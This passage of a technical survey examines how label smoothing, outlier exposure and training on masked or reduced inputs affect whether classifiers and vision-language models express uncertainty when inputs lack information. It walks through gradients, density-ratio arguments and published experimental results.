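| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

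A sketch of a dog is unlike the training photos, but it contains enough information to identify a dog. These results therefore concern out-of-distribution inputs rather than inputs that lack information. Xia and colleagues also show a few photos that could have several labels, on which the smoothed model was confidently wrong. These photos are closer to inputs that lack information, but Xia and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

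The effect also occurs with data other than images. In a small test on film reviews, smoothing reduced a text classifier's overall error rate but worsened its ranking. The effect was weaker on two datasets of customer records, perhaps because the models fitted that simpler data well. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that many popular calibration methods make wrong predictions harder to detect.

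### Why smoothing disturbs the ranking

Xia and colleagues explain the effect through the gradient, which determines how training changes each score. Let z_k be the score for label k, q_k the model's probability for it and p_k its true probability given the input. For ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient is

∂L/∂z_k = q_k − p_k.

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so it lowers the score if the model's probability is too high and raises it if the probability is too low. Smoothing replaces p_k with the smoothed target, which gives

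∂L/∂z_k = q_k − (1 − α)p_k − α/K.

Subtracting the first gradient from the second leaves the part due to smoothing:

αp_k − α/K.

The term α/K adds the same amount to every label's score, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Only αp_k can affect them, by lowering each score in proportion to the true probability of its label.

The model predicts the label with the largest score. That label's true probability is the chance that the prediction is right, so the downward push on the largest score is α times that chance. Suppose a model is equally confident about two images but has a 95% chance of being right about the first and a 40% chance for the second. With α = 0.1, the push is 0.095 for the first and 0.04 for the second. Smoothing therefore tends to reduce confidence more on the image where the model is more likely to be right.

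This is consistent with the email example, in which smoothing preserved the order. A perfectly fitted model would never be equally confident about these two images. The problem arises because real models fit some inputs better than others. Xia and colleagues found signs of this problem in their trained models. Among smoothed predictions with similar softmax confidence, the largest score tended to be higher when the prediction was wrong. Without smoothing, the largest score differed little between right and wrong predictions.

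In practice, each training example has a single label. Smoothing pushes down that label's score, which is the largest score when the model's prediction is right. When the prediction is wrong, this weakens the correction that cross-entropy would otherwise make, an effect Zhou and colleagues call error amplification. Adding only the error amplification part of smoothing to DeiT-Small's training lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 73.6%, while adding only the other part raised it to 76.0%. Their alternative, MaxSup, avoids error amplification by pushing down the largest score whether or not the prediction is right. It reached 76.1%, slightly above the 75.9% for ordinary smoothing. Like ordinary smoothing, MaxSup applies to every input, whether or not information is missing.

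The gradient argument suggests that smoothing could make models worse at noticing missing information. Predictions on insufficient inputs are often wrong, so if a model starts out equally confident about a complete input and an insufficient one, smoothing should reduce its confidence more on the complete one. None of these experiments removed decisive information from inputs to test this.

### Repairing the ranking

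Xia and colleagues recommend a correction called logit normalization, which Cattelan and Silva (2023) proposed in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. It leaves the trained model unchanged but replaces its highest softmax probability with a different measure of confidence, the largest score divided by the overall size of all the scores:

confidence = max_k z_k / (Σ_k |z_k|^p)^(1/p).

Here p is not a probability but a whole number that the user chooses by testing the ranking on labelled examples.

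Scores of 2 and 1 give the same softmax probabilities as scores of 4 and 3 (0.73 and 0.27). But with p = 2, the overall sizes are √5 and 5, so the new confidence is 0.89 for the first pair and 0.80 for the second. In smoothed models, a higher largest score is a sign of error, so this change moves wrong predictions down the ranking. The full method first subtracts the average score, which would cancel the difference in this two-label example. In Xia's ImageNet tests, the average was close to zero, so subtracting it had almost no effect.

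Normalization recovered most of the selective performance lost to smoothing, and made little difference to models trained without smoothing. Even after normalization, a large mislabelled area in one street scene still ranked among the model's confident predictions. Normalization also can't add information that the scores lack. If a model produces the same scores for a passage with and without the sentence about John's wedding, its confidence will be the same for both.

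## What does outlier exposure teach a model?

Outlier exposure is meant to make a classifier less confident only about inputs that don't belong to its task, whereas label smoothing makes it less confident about everything. The classifier is also trained on a second dataset of outliers, which are inputs it was never meant to classify, and learns to give every label equal probability for them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* so that classifiers could flag unusual inputs, such as signs of an unknown disease or a failing sensor, for a person to check.

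### Two datasets, two targets

The usual procedure starts with a trained classifier and fine-tunes it on both datasets at once. Inputs from the task keep their ordinary labels and the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Outliers have no label, so the loss compares the output with a uniform distribution instead. With K labels, the total is

L = E_task[−ln q_y(x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k ln q_k(x′)],

where E is an average over each dataset, x is a task input with label y, x′ is an outlier, q is the classifier's output and λ sets the weight of the second term.

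Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives an outlier a 0.91 probability of being a cat and 0.01 for each of the other labels. The second term is then

−(1/10)(ln 0.91 + 9 ln 0.01) ≈ 4.15 nats.

The loss on an outlier reaches its minimum of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, when the classifier gives every label a probability of 0.1. On a task photo of a cat, a confident prediction of "cat" can have a loss of only 0.09 nats. To keep both loss terms low, the classifier has to distinguish inputs from the two datasets.

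Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when some labels are much more common than others, the target for outliers could be the labels' overall frequencies. For the shop that sorts emails into complaints and enquiries, the target would be 0.7/0.3 instead of 0.5/0.5. They found that the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets.

### Results on images and text

Hendrycks and colleagues used large collections of web photos as outliers for image classifiers and sentences from Wikipedia as outliers for text classifiers. They tested whether low confidence could pick out new outliers from other datasets. The table shows the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier wrongly flagged when it caught 95% of the outliers (90% for text). AUROC is the chance that a random outlier gets lower confidence than a random ordinary input.

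| Task | False alarms before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Small photos, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Small photos, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Photos, 200 classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.67 | 0.91 |
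| Newsgroup posts | 42.4% | 4.9% | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 43.5% | 0.8% | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 74.9% | 27.3% | 0.62 | 0.89 |

They set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, values that barely affected accuracy on the original task. The effect also extended to outliers quite different from those used in training. The house-number classifier was trained with only natural photos as outliers, but it became better at flagging emojis and letters from street signs too.

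Researchers still often compare new methods with outlier exposure, as in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). Outlier exposure's results on newer benchmarks are more mixed. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods and separated "near" outliers, which resemble the task data, from "far" ones. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the AUROC for near outliers from 0.80 to 0.88, while three other methods that train on outliers reached at most 0.81. But on 200 classes of larger photos, it raised the AUROC for near outliers only from 0.83 to 0.85 and lowered it for far ones from 0.90 to 0.89. ASH, a method that adjusts an ordinary classifier after training and needs no outliers, reached 0.94 on the far ones.

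The good result on CIFAR-100 partly reflects the choice of training outliers, which resembled one of the test sets. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) used a different outlier collection and found much less benefit on near outliers. They set the threshold so that a CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 95% of the images from its own task. Outlier exposure then cut the share of house numbers it wrongly accepted from 48% to 10%, and of celebrity faces from 76% to under 1%. For CIFAR-100 photos, which show objects similar to those in CIFAR-10, the share fell only from 60% to 54%. When a CIFAR-100 classifier was tested on CIFAR-10 photos, the share rose from 81% to 85%.

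Several variants therefore try to produce outliers closer to the task. Some mix outliers with task images, and others create artificial outliers in the network's internal representation. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that, for a CIFAR-100 classifier, generated images resembling CIFAR-100 worked better as training outliers than more distant datasets did. *BootOOD* (2025) cautions that even carefully chosen outliers may miss the fine distinctions that matter for inputs close to the task, and that training a model to handle many kinds of outlier can reduce its accuracy.

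### A boundary between two sources

Bitterwolf and colleagues also worked out what an ideally trained model would output. An input x may turn up in either dataset, with density p_task(x) in one and p_out(x) in the other. When it comes from the task data, its labels follow p(y | x). When it comes from the outliers, its target is uniform. As with any cross-entropy loss, the best output is the average of the targets, weighted by how often each occurs:

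q(y | x) = w(x) p(y | x) + (1 − w(x))/K,

where

w(x) = p_task(x) / (p_task(x) + λ p_out(x)).

Dividing the top and bottom by p_out(x) gives w = r/(r + λ), where r = p_task(x)/p_out(x) is the density ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the input is in the task data than among the outliers. If r is large, w is close to 1 and the model gives its ordinary forecast. If r is close to 0, the forecast is nearly uniform.

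This has the same form as the best forecast under label smoothing, (1 − α)p(y | x) + α/K, with α = 1 − w(x). Outlier exposure is in effect label smoothing that gets stronger as an input looks more like an outlier.

Suppose the shop uses legal letters as its outliers, with λ = 1. An email in the usual style is 99 times likelier among the shop's emails than among the letters, so w = 0.99. An angry customer who happens to be a lawyer writes an email that is nine times likelier among the letters, so w = 0.1. The best forecasts are:

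| Email | "Complaint" without outlier exposure | w | "Complaint" with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear complaint in the usual style | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| "My order", body missing | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.797 |
| Clear complaint in legal style | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The classifier was already uncertain about the email with the missing body, and outlier exposure hardly changed that forecast. The lawyer's email contains everything needed to classify it, yet of the three emails, it is now the one the classifier is least confident about. In the formula, missing information affects p(y | x), which ordinary training already aims to learn. Outlier exposure adds only w, which depends on where the input seems to come from.

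The formula describes an ideal model, and real networks may learn something else from the same data. But experiments by Bitterwolf et al. suggest that most of the benefit comes from learning to distinguish task images from outliers. They trained a separate network to do only this, without showing it any class labels. With CIFAR-10 as the task, this network wrongly accepted an average of 23% of new outliers, compared with 53% for an ordinary classifier and 15% for one trained with outlier exposure. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 33%, 68% and 35%.

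Models can also tell the sources apart by surface cues. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images with added noise as outliers, the classifier quickly learned to recognize the noise and got no better at detecting other outliers. In the text experiments, they had to edit the outliers to look more like the task data so that the network couldn't easily tell which dataset a sentence came from. More varied outliers also helped. Raising the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30 considerably improved detection for a CIFAR-10 classifier, though adding more made little difference.

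### Unfamiliar inputs and insufficient inputs

For a model trained to answer questions about encyclopedia articles, familiar and unfamiliar inputs can each contain or lack the answer:

| | Contains the answer | Lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An article says that John married in Boston. Where did he marry? | An article gives only John's birthplace. Where did he marry? |
| **Unfamiliar** | A shipping contract names Rotterdam as the port of delivery. What is the port? | A shipping contract leaves the port of delivery blank. What is the port? |

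If the outliers are contracts, outlier exposure trains the model to be unsure about both questions in the bottom row but not about either question in the top row. Being unsure is right for the blank contract but wrong for the contract that names Rotterdam. A test that included only the top-left and bottom-right cases would make the method look perfect.

The outliers in the image experiments don't fit neatly into the right-hand column either. An emoji shown to a house-number classifier has no correct label because "emoji" isn't on the list of labels, not because the image lacks information. Showing the classifier an emoji is closer to asking a question with a false premise, such as where John got married when he never did.

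Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, but they start from the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. They are concerned that researchers treat uncertainty about the label as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Some ordinary ImageNet photos show several objects, each with its own label, and classifiers are rightly less certain about these. Scores based on this uncertainty separated such photos from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This is a failure if the goal is to detect unfamiliar images, but a model that is meant to notice when an input supports more than one answer should express uncertainty about those photos.

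Li's team also measured how outlier exposure affects accuracy on unfamiliar inputs that do have a correct label. They trained one CIFAR-10 classifier normally and another with outlier exposure, then tested both on images of the same ten classes from sources unlike the training data. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10%. This is the problem with the Rotterdam contract, though accuracy may also have fallen because the outliers made the network worse at recognizing objects in general. In the formula, mixing in a uniform distribution lowers confidence without changing which label is most probable, so an ideal model would lose no accuracy.

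An "anything else" label lets a model decline, but the model still depends on the outliers it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

### Evidence from question answering

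In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested how well unfamiliarity predicts that a model should abstain. They trained a model on questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and tested it on five other datasets, including trivia, news articles and search results. All the questions were supposed to be answerable. The model got 81% right on SQuAD, 40–48% on four of the other datasets and 18% on the fifth. Unfamiliar questions were harder, but declining all of them would have lost many correct answers.

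They then mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions equally and compared three ways of deciding when to abstain, each of which had to keep accuracy at 80% on the questions the model answered. The model could answer 48% of the questions using its own confidence, and 56% using a separate program that predicted whether its answer would be wrong. It could answer 38% when a program of the same type, with the same features, instead predicted whether the question was unfamiliar.

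Neither of the two better methods could reliably identify unanswerable questions. On SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset that includes questions the passage can't answer, the error predictor scored 54.0% and the model's own confidence 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the majority response. The unanswerable questions look much like the answerable ones, and the original model gets every unanswerable question wrong because it always picks an answer from the passage. Training the model on unanswerable questions made almost no difference to how well it abstained on unfamiliar ones. Kamath and colleagues conclude that identifying unanswerable questions and abstaining on unfamiliar ones are very different tasks.

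None of these systems used the outlier exposure loss, so the results support the distinction between unfamiliar and insufficient inputs but don't measure the effect of that loss. The five datasets also included some questions that couldn't be answered from their passages. For one pair of datasets, Kamath's team looked at 100 trivia questions on which the error predictor had abstained but the model would have been right. In a quarter of them, the passage didn't contain enough evidence for the answer, so abstaining was arguably the right response even though it counted as an error.

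### Could better outliers teach the right lesson?

The method does not require outliers to come from a distant source. If the outliers differed from the task data only in lacking the answer, separating the two datasets would mean separating sufficient inputs from insufficient ones. The density-ratio account supports this defence, because the model would have to look for the answer to tell the datasets apart.

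Some attempts to create near outliers in text aim for examples that read like the task data but belong to none of its categories. In *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) used one language model to suggest new categories for a classification task and another to write examples of them. Ordinary outlier exposure on these examples cut accuracy on a question-classification dataset from 96.6% to 71.3%, apparently because some of the generated questions did belong to existing categories. On three other datasets, accuracy fell by an average of only 0.6 points.

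Their solution was a gentler loss. Instead of demanding a uniform output, it penalizes the model only when it is more confident about a generated example than about a real one:

max(0, c(x′) − c(x)),

where c is the highest probability in the model's output. This largely preserved accuracy and improved detection. It would also suit insufficient inputs better than a uniform target would. The classifier could keep its honest 0.8 for the "My order" email without a penalty, so long as it was more confident about complete emails. But Xu and colleagues' outliers are new kinds of input, and their experiments don't test whether a model notices that a familiar kind lacks the answer.

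Zhang, Ho and Vasconcelos (2023), in *Toward Unsupervised Realistic Visual Question Answering*, came closer to testing this. They randomly paired images and questions from a model's own training data, so a question about cake might go with a picture of a cat. The model learned to give every answer a low probability for these pairs. Each image and question also appeared in its original, answerable pair, so the model couldn't detect a mismatch from either one alone and had to compare them.

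The researchers tested the models on about 29,000 questions that human annotators had judged unanswerable from the image. The score, out of 100, combined correct answers to answerable questions with rejection of unanswerable ones. Training on random pairs raised the score of a model called LXMERT by 18 points on questions that had little to do with the image and by 9 on more closely related ones. When the researchers took a question that fitted the image and changed only an object's attributes or position in it, the gain was 4 points.

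The density ratio offers an explanation for this pattern. Random pairing makes the outlier density p(image) × p(question), so the ratio is

r = p(image, question) / (p(image) p(question)).

Here, r measures how much more likely people are to ask a question about a given image than about a random one. It is low for a question about cake paired with a picture of a cat. But people might well ask where John married after reading an article about his life, so r could be high even if the article doesn't mention a wedding. The model learns whether the question is relevant to the input, which is useful but different from learning whether the input contains the answer.

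Training on random pairs also teaches the model some wrong lessons, since only 77 of the 100 that the researchers checked were unanswerable. Training only on pairs in which the question seemed to match the image barely helped with the subtlest questions and lowered performance by 7 points on the most obvious mismatches. Zhang, Ho and Vasconcelos take this as evidence that variety matters. Another possible explanation is that the closer matches included more questions that the image did answer.

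To teach a model to notice missing information, the outliers would need answerable counterparts that share their other features. Suppose half the outliers ask about weddings, compared with 1% of the task data. Based on the question alone, r = 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so with λ = 1, w is also about 0.02. A model could do well in training by being unsure about every wedding, including John's in Boston. If each wedding question among the outliers has a counterpart in the task data, with a passage that does give the place, r for the question alone rises to about 1. The model then can't tell from the question which dataset the input came from, so it has to check the passage. The passages would also need to match in length, style and topic, or the model could rely on one of those differences instead.

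The training data would also need both answerable and unanswerable examples of unfamiliar inputs. A contract that names Rotterdam as the port would keep its ordinary answer, and one that leaves the port blank would count as an outlier. Otherwise, the model could keep expressing uncertainty just because an input contains legal language.

Such a dataset would be expensive to build because someone would have to check whether each input contains the answer. Much of the appeal of outlier exposure is that developers can download outliers in bulk without labelling them. The "outliers" in this dataset would be training examples labelled as insufficient.

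## What does training for high entropy on damaged inputs teach?

Outliers are easy to download, but they differ from the task data in many ways besides lacking an answer. A developer can instead damage the task's own inputs and train the model to spread its probability across all the answers on them. A damaged question about a passage keeps the topic and vocabulary of the original, so the missing information should stand out more. But the damage also leaves traces, such as a black patch or a two-word question, and the model may learn to respond to those.

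### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found a way to produce damaged inputs on which a model stays confident. Input reduction starts with a complete input x and the model's answer y. The importance of a word x_i is the probability that y loses without it:

g(x_i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i).

The procedure deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the remaining words and repeats, as long as the model's answer stays the same. Feng and colleagues also followed several alternative deletions at each step to find the shortest possible version of the input.

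In one passage, John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answers correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cuts the question to the word "did". The model still answers "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rises to 0.91.

In another example, the passage gives the practice grounds of two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The model assigns probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89 to the start and end of the right answer. The first word removed is "Broncos", which leaves a question that fits both teams, but the probabilities barely change, to 0.92 and 0.88.

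Feng's team ran input reduction on three tasks: answering questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), answering questions about images (VQA), and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). Often only one or two words remained. People found the reduced inputs much harder than the models did. On SQuAD questions that the model had answered correctly, people's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, fell from 80.58 to 31.72. On VQA, their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%.

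These fragments do retain some information. On SNLI's contradictions, people still chose the right label 61% of the time, so a well-calibrated forecast would be less certain than the model's but not uniform. When Feng and colleagues gave reduced SNLI inputs to a second model of a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. This suggests both models had learned the same shortcuts from the training data.

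The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards, but newer models can behave similarly. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) masked the main lesion in 200 skin images. MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually a common skin cancer. When prompted to describe the image first, it abstained on 72%. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on pairs of physics videos in which one change makes the outcome impossible to determine, and the models rarely abstained. In text, Lei and Liu found that models repeated a correct answer on 18–22% of questions when given an unanswerable version of the same input.

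### Training on the reduced inputs

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned their models to be confident about complete inputs and unsure about reduced ones. The objective, which training maximizes, is

Σ ln f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)),

where x is a complete input with label y, x̃ is a reduced input, H is entropy and λ sets the weight of the second term. The confidence penalty also rewards entropy, but on ordinary inputs. Here, the reward applies only to the fragments. The value of λ was 0.001 for the two text tasks and 0.0001 for VQA.

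| Task | Model's score on complete inputs | Words left after reduction | Human score on reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 |
| SNLI (human score averaged over three labels) | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 46.97 → 48.92 |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 |

The fine-tuned models did as well as before on complete inputs, and input reduction could remove fewer words before their answers changed. The Tesla question now shrinks only to "spend Astor money on ?", which a person could probably still answer, and the model's confidence on it is 0.52.

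As a control, Feng's team cut the training questions at random to the same lengths. Training on these neither improved accuracy nor made the reduced questions longer. This suggests that the model trained on the original reduced questions didn't just learn to distrust short questions, since it could have learned that from random cuts too. The results probably differ because input reduction searches for fragments on which the model is wrongly confident, whereas the model may already be unsure about many random fragments.

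The experiment is weaker evidence that the models became sensitive to missing information. Part of the rise in human scores reflects longer questions. The fragments used in training all had the same target, maximum entropy, so training included no broken questions that the models were supposed to answer. A model that had become uncertain on any ungrammatical input would probably change its answer sooner during reduction, which would also leave longer questions. One could separate the two explanations by deleting either "Broncos" or "Super" from the question about practice grounds, since both deletions damage the sentence but only the first makes it ambiguous.

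### Two losses with the same target

Other methods replace the entropy reward with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution u to the model's output q, KL(u‖q), which outlier exposure also uses in effect. Both losses are lowest when q is uniform, but they push the model towards it differently. For the score z_k of label k, the gradients are

- for KL(u‖q): q_k − 1/K,
- for −H(q): q_k(ln q_k + H(q)).

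With three labels, and the remaining probability split equally between the other two, the downward push on the top score is:

| Confidence in top label | Push from KL(u‖q) | Push from entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.173 |
| 0.90 | 0.567 | 0.260 |
| 0.99 | 0.657 | 0.052 |
| 0.999 | 0.666 | 0.008 |

Rewarding entropy and minimizing KL(u‖q) have almost the same effect when the model is already unsure. As the model approaches certainty, the entropy reward's push shrinks to zero, while the KL loss's push keeps growing slightly. The entropy reward therefore does least for the inputs on which the model is most overconfident. At a confidence of 0.999, the KL loss pushes almost 90 times as hard as the entropy reward.

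This may have mattered less for Feng and colleagues than the table suggests. They optimized the two terms with separate copies of Adam, which scales its updates by the size of recent gradients, so a small gradient or a small λ doesn't necessarily produce a small update. Within a batch, though, a fragment the model is nearly certain about would still affect the update less than one it is moderately confident about.

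### Marking the regions that matter

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, had better information about which parts of an input are decisive. In one of their datasets, VQA-HAT, people answered questions about blurred images by using a mouse to sharpen the regions they needed to see, and those regions were recorded. In another, CLEVR-XAI, the scenes are computer-generated, so the correct regions are known exactly. An object detector turns each image into a set of boxes, and the model receives a vector of numbers for each box. To hide a box, Ying and colleagues replaced every number in its vector with −1.

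Suppose the question is what color the cube is. The uncertainty objective hides the cube, keeps the rest of the scene and trains the model towards a uniform output:

L_unc = KL(u ‖ f(x without important boxes)).

A companion, the sufficiency objective, hides everything except the cube and keeps the correct label:

L_suff = −ln f(y | x with only important boxes).

The complete method, VisFIS, adds two more objectives. One rewards the model for relying on the regions that humans marked, and the other penalizes it for relying on unimportant regions.

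Ying and colleagues trained a network called UpDn on CLEVR-XAI with different combinations of these objectives. All the figures are percentages:

| Added objective | Accuracy on whole images | Accuracy with only important regions | Confidence with only unimportant regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.37 | 48.82 | 55.17 |
| Uncertainty | 71.30 | 10.75 | 4.16 |
| Sufficiency | 71.87 | 76.94 | 81.42 |
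| Sufficiency, with random regions | 71.73 | 73.59 | 60.93 |
| Uncertainty and sufficiency | 72.33 | 77.83 | 41.68 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 72.82 | 76.65 | 43.64 |

The uncertainty objective cut the model's average confidence on uninformative images from 55.17% to 4.16%, but it also cut accuracy from 48.82% to 10.75% on images that kept the important regions. For example, the model could no longer name the color of a cube that was still visible. A test on whole images would have missed this, because accuracy there hardly changed.

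The model most likely learned to be unsure whenever an image was masked. In training, images with hidden boxes always had a uniform target and whole images always had a real label, so the model could satisfy both losses by checking for vectors of −1s, without working out whether the visible boxes answered the question.

This is an inference, but another of Ying's measurements supports it. The researchers estimated which boxes each model relied on most, then hid boxes in order of importance. Hiding the least important 50–90% lowered the uncertainty-trained model's confidence by an average of 73 points, while hiding the most important 10–50% lowered it by 42. The ordinary model's confidence fell by 35 and 48 points, respectively. The estimates of importance are imperfect, but the uncertainty-trained model seems to have responded more to how much was hidden than to what was hidden.

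A measure of consistency was misleading here. It tracks how often the model gives the same answer when it sees only the important regions as when it also sees some unimportant ones. The uncertainty objective raised this agreement from 77.89% to 86.58%, even though most answers based on important regions alone were wrong. A model that gives the same default answer to every heavily masked image would also score high on this measure.

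### Pairing insufficient inputs with sufficient ones

On its own, the sufficiency objective caused the opposite mistake, overconfidence. Confidence on images without the important regions rose to 81.42%, presumably because every masked image in training had contained the answer. Choosing the visible regions at random during training led to lower confidence, 60.93%, probably because some of the training images then lacked the answer.

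When Ying and colleagues combined the uncertainty and sufficiency objectives, the presence of a mask no longer indicated which target applied, so the model had to rely on what was still visible. Accuracy with the important regions was 77.83%, and confidence without them was 41.68%. Hiding the boxes least important to the model no longer reduced its confidence, while hiding the most important ones reduced it by 37 points. A model that is sensitive to missing information should show this pattern.

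An average confidence of 41.68% is still far above what a uniform distribution over the answers would give, but some of that confidence may be justified. If the question is whether there is a cube, "yes" and "no" are much better guesses than "purple".

A model could also tell the insufficient version of an image from the sufficient one partly by counting masks. In CLEVR-XAI, the network receives about 15 boxes per image. If three of them matter, the insufficient version hides those three and the sufficient version hides the other twelve. A stricter design would hide three important boxes in one version and three unimportant boxes in the other, as in a matched deletion pair.

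Earlier research had found that training on human marks improved accuracy just as much when the marks were random, which raised the possibility that the marks themselves contributed nothing. Ying and colleagues therefore repeated their training with random marks. They measured accuracy on an out-of-distribution test with a different mix of questions:

| Training | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|
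| Ordinary | 36.80% |
| VisFIS | 43.78% |
| VisFIS, all marks random | 33.28% |
| VisFIS, random marks for sufficiency only | 36.70% |
| VisFIS, random marks for uncertainty only | 41.87% |

The marks helped mainly through the sufficiency objective. When only the uncertainty objective used random marks, the model kept most of its gain. But this control measured accuracy on whole images, so random marks might still have harmed the model's ability to detect missing information.

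Ying and colleagues also tested whether low confidence on uninformative images predicts good performance on the out-of-distribution test. Across their UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation was only 0.021, compared with 0.863 for accuracy on familiar questions. On two datasets of ordinary photos, VQA-HAT and GQA, the correlations were 0.530 and 0.459, compared with 0.850 and 0.859 for accuracy on familiar questions. They conclude that they can't recommend the measure as a guide to generalization. That seems right, but it isn't a reason to stop measuring uncertainty on uninformative images, because the out-of-distribution questions all came with whole images. A model can do well on those and still invent an answer when the object in question is hidden.

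### How models interpret a mask

Masking part of an input can affect a model's answers even if the model was not trained on masked inputs. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out patches of a photo pushes an image classifier towards labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image hidden, the predictions had little relation to what was still visible. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example in which masking unimportant regions of a scan shifts predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumor is still visible.

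The pattern of the mask matters too. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a mask cut to the outline of an object can reveal what it hides. The same study found that accuracy fell faster when randomly chosen patches were hidden than when the most prominent regions were hidden first. If masks only removed information, we would expect hiding the prominent regions first to lower accuracy faster. Adding gray patches to the training images made the drop much smaller, which suggests that some of it came from the masks being unfamiliar.

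Masking text has a similar problem. In *MASKER*, Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) wanted classifiers to rely less on single keywords. A classifier that recognizes articles about Apple by the company's name may also put "I ate an apple this morning" in that category. Their method hides many of the words that aren't keywords and trains the model towards a uniform output on what is left. They tested it on product reviews, using AUROC to measure how well the classifier's confidence separated familiar categories from new ones. AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.826 when the keywords were chosen using the model's attention, and to 0.815 when they were chosen at random.

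Random choices therefore did nearly as well here, unlike in Feng's experiment, perhaps because the model mostly learned to recognize heavily masked text. That would also help explain the small gain, since the test reviews had no masks. Moon and colleagues point out that the method doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary reviews because it applies only to unrealistic, masked ones. But the masks also give the model an easy way to tell which target applies. A second objective, which trains the model to work out hidden keywords from their context, raised AUROC to 0.833 on its own and to 0.855 combined with the first.

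The clearest recent evidence comes from *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, which trains models to decline in words instead of raising their entropy. The researchers retrained one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with different sets of images. The first three columns of figures show how often it answered as if an unsuitable image supported the question, and the last shows how often it declined when the image was the right one:

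| Images used in training | Blank image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain | Declined on right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and blank | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right and wrong (same domain) | 62% | 25% | 5% | 11% |
| Right, blank and both kinds of wrong | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

Adding blank images to a training set of correct images worked perfectly for blank images but made almost no difference for wrong ones, because the model had learned to recognize a black rectangle. Training it to decline to answer when the image was wrong but from the same domain, such as a different patient's chest X-ray, required it to compare the image with the question. This also helped with wrong images from other domains, but much less with blank images.

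Training on every kind of image gave the best overall result, but the model then declined to answer 22% of questions paired with the right image. Blurring those images raised the rate to 75%. Declining could be appropriate, since a blurred X-ray may no longer show a fracture, but the model could also be relying on blur as another surface cue. To find out, one would have to blur images whose questions remain easy to answer, such as whether a photo was taken by day or at night.

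### Newer uses in vision-language and language models

Several recent methods also compare a model's outputs on whole and damaged images, but they are designed to improve accuracy. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to reinforcement learning that rewards a large divergence between the two outputs, KL(q_whole‖q_masked). The masked version typically hides 60% of the image. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose by 4.4–17.5% relative to ordinary reinforcement learning.

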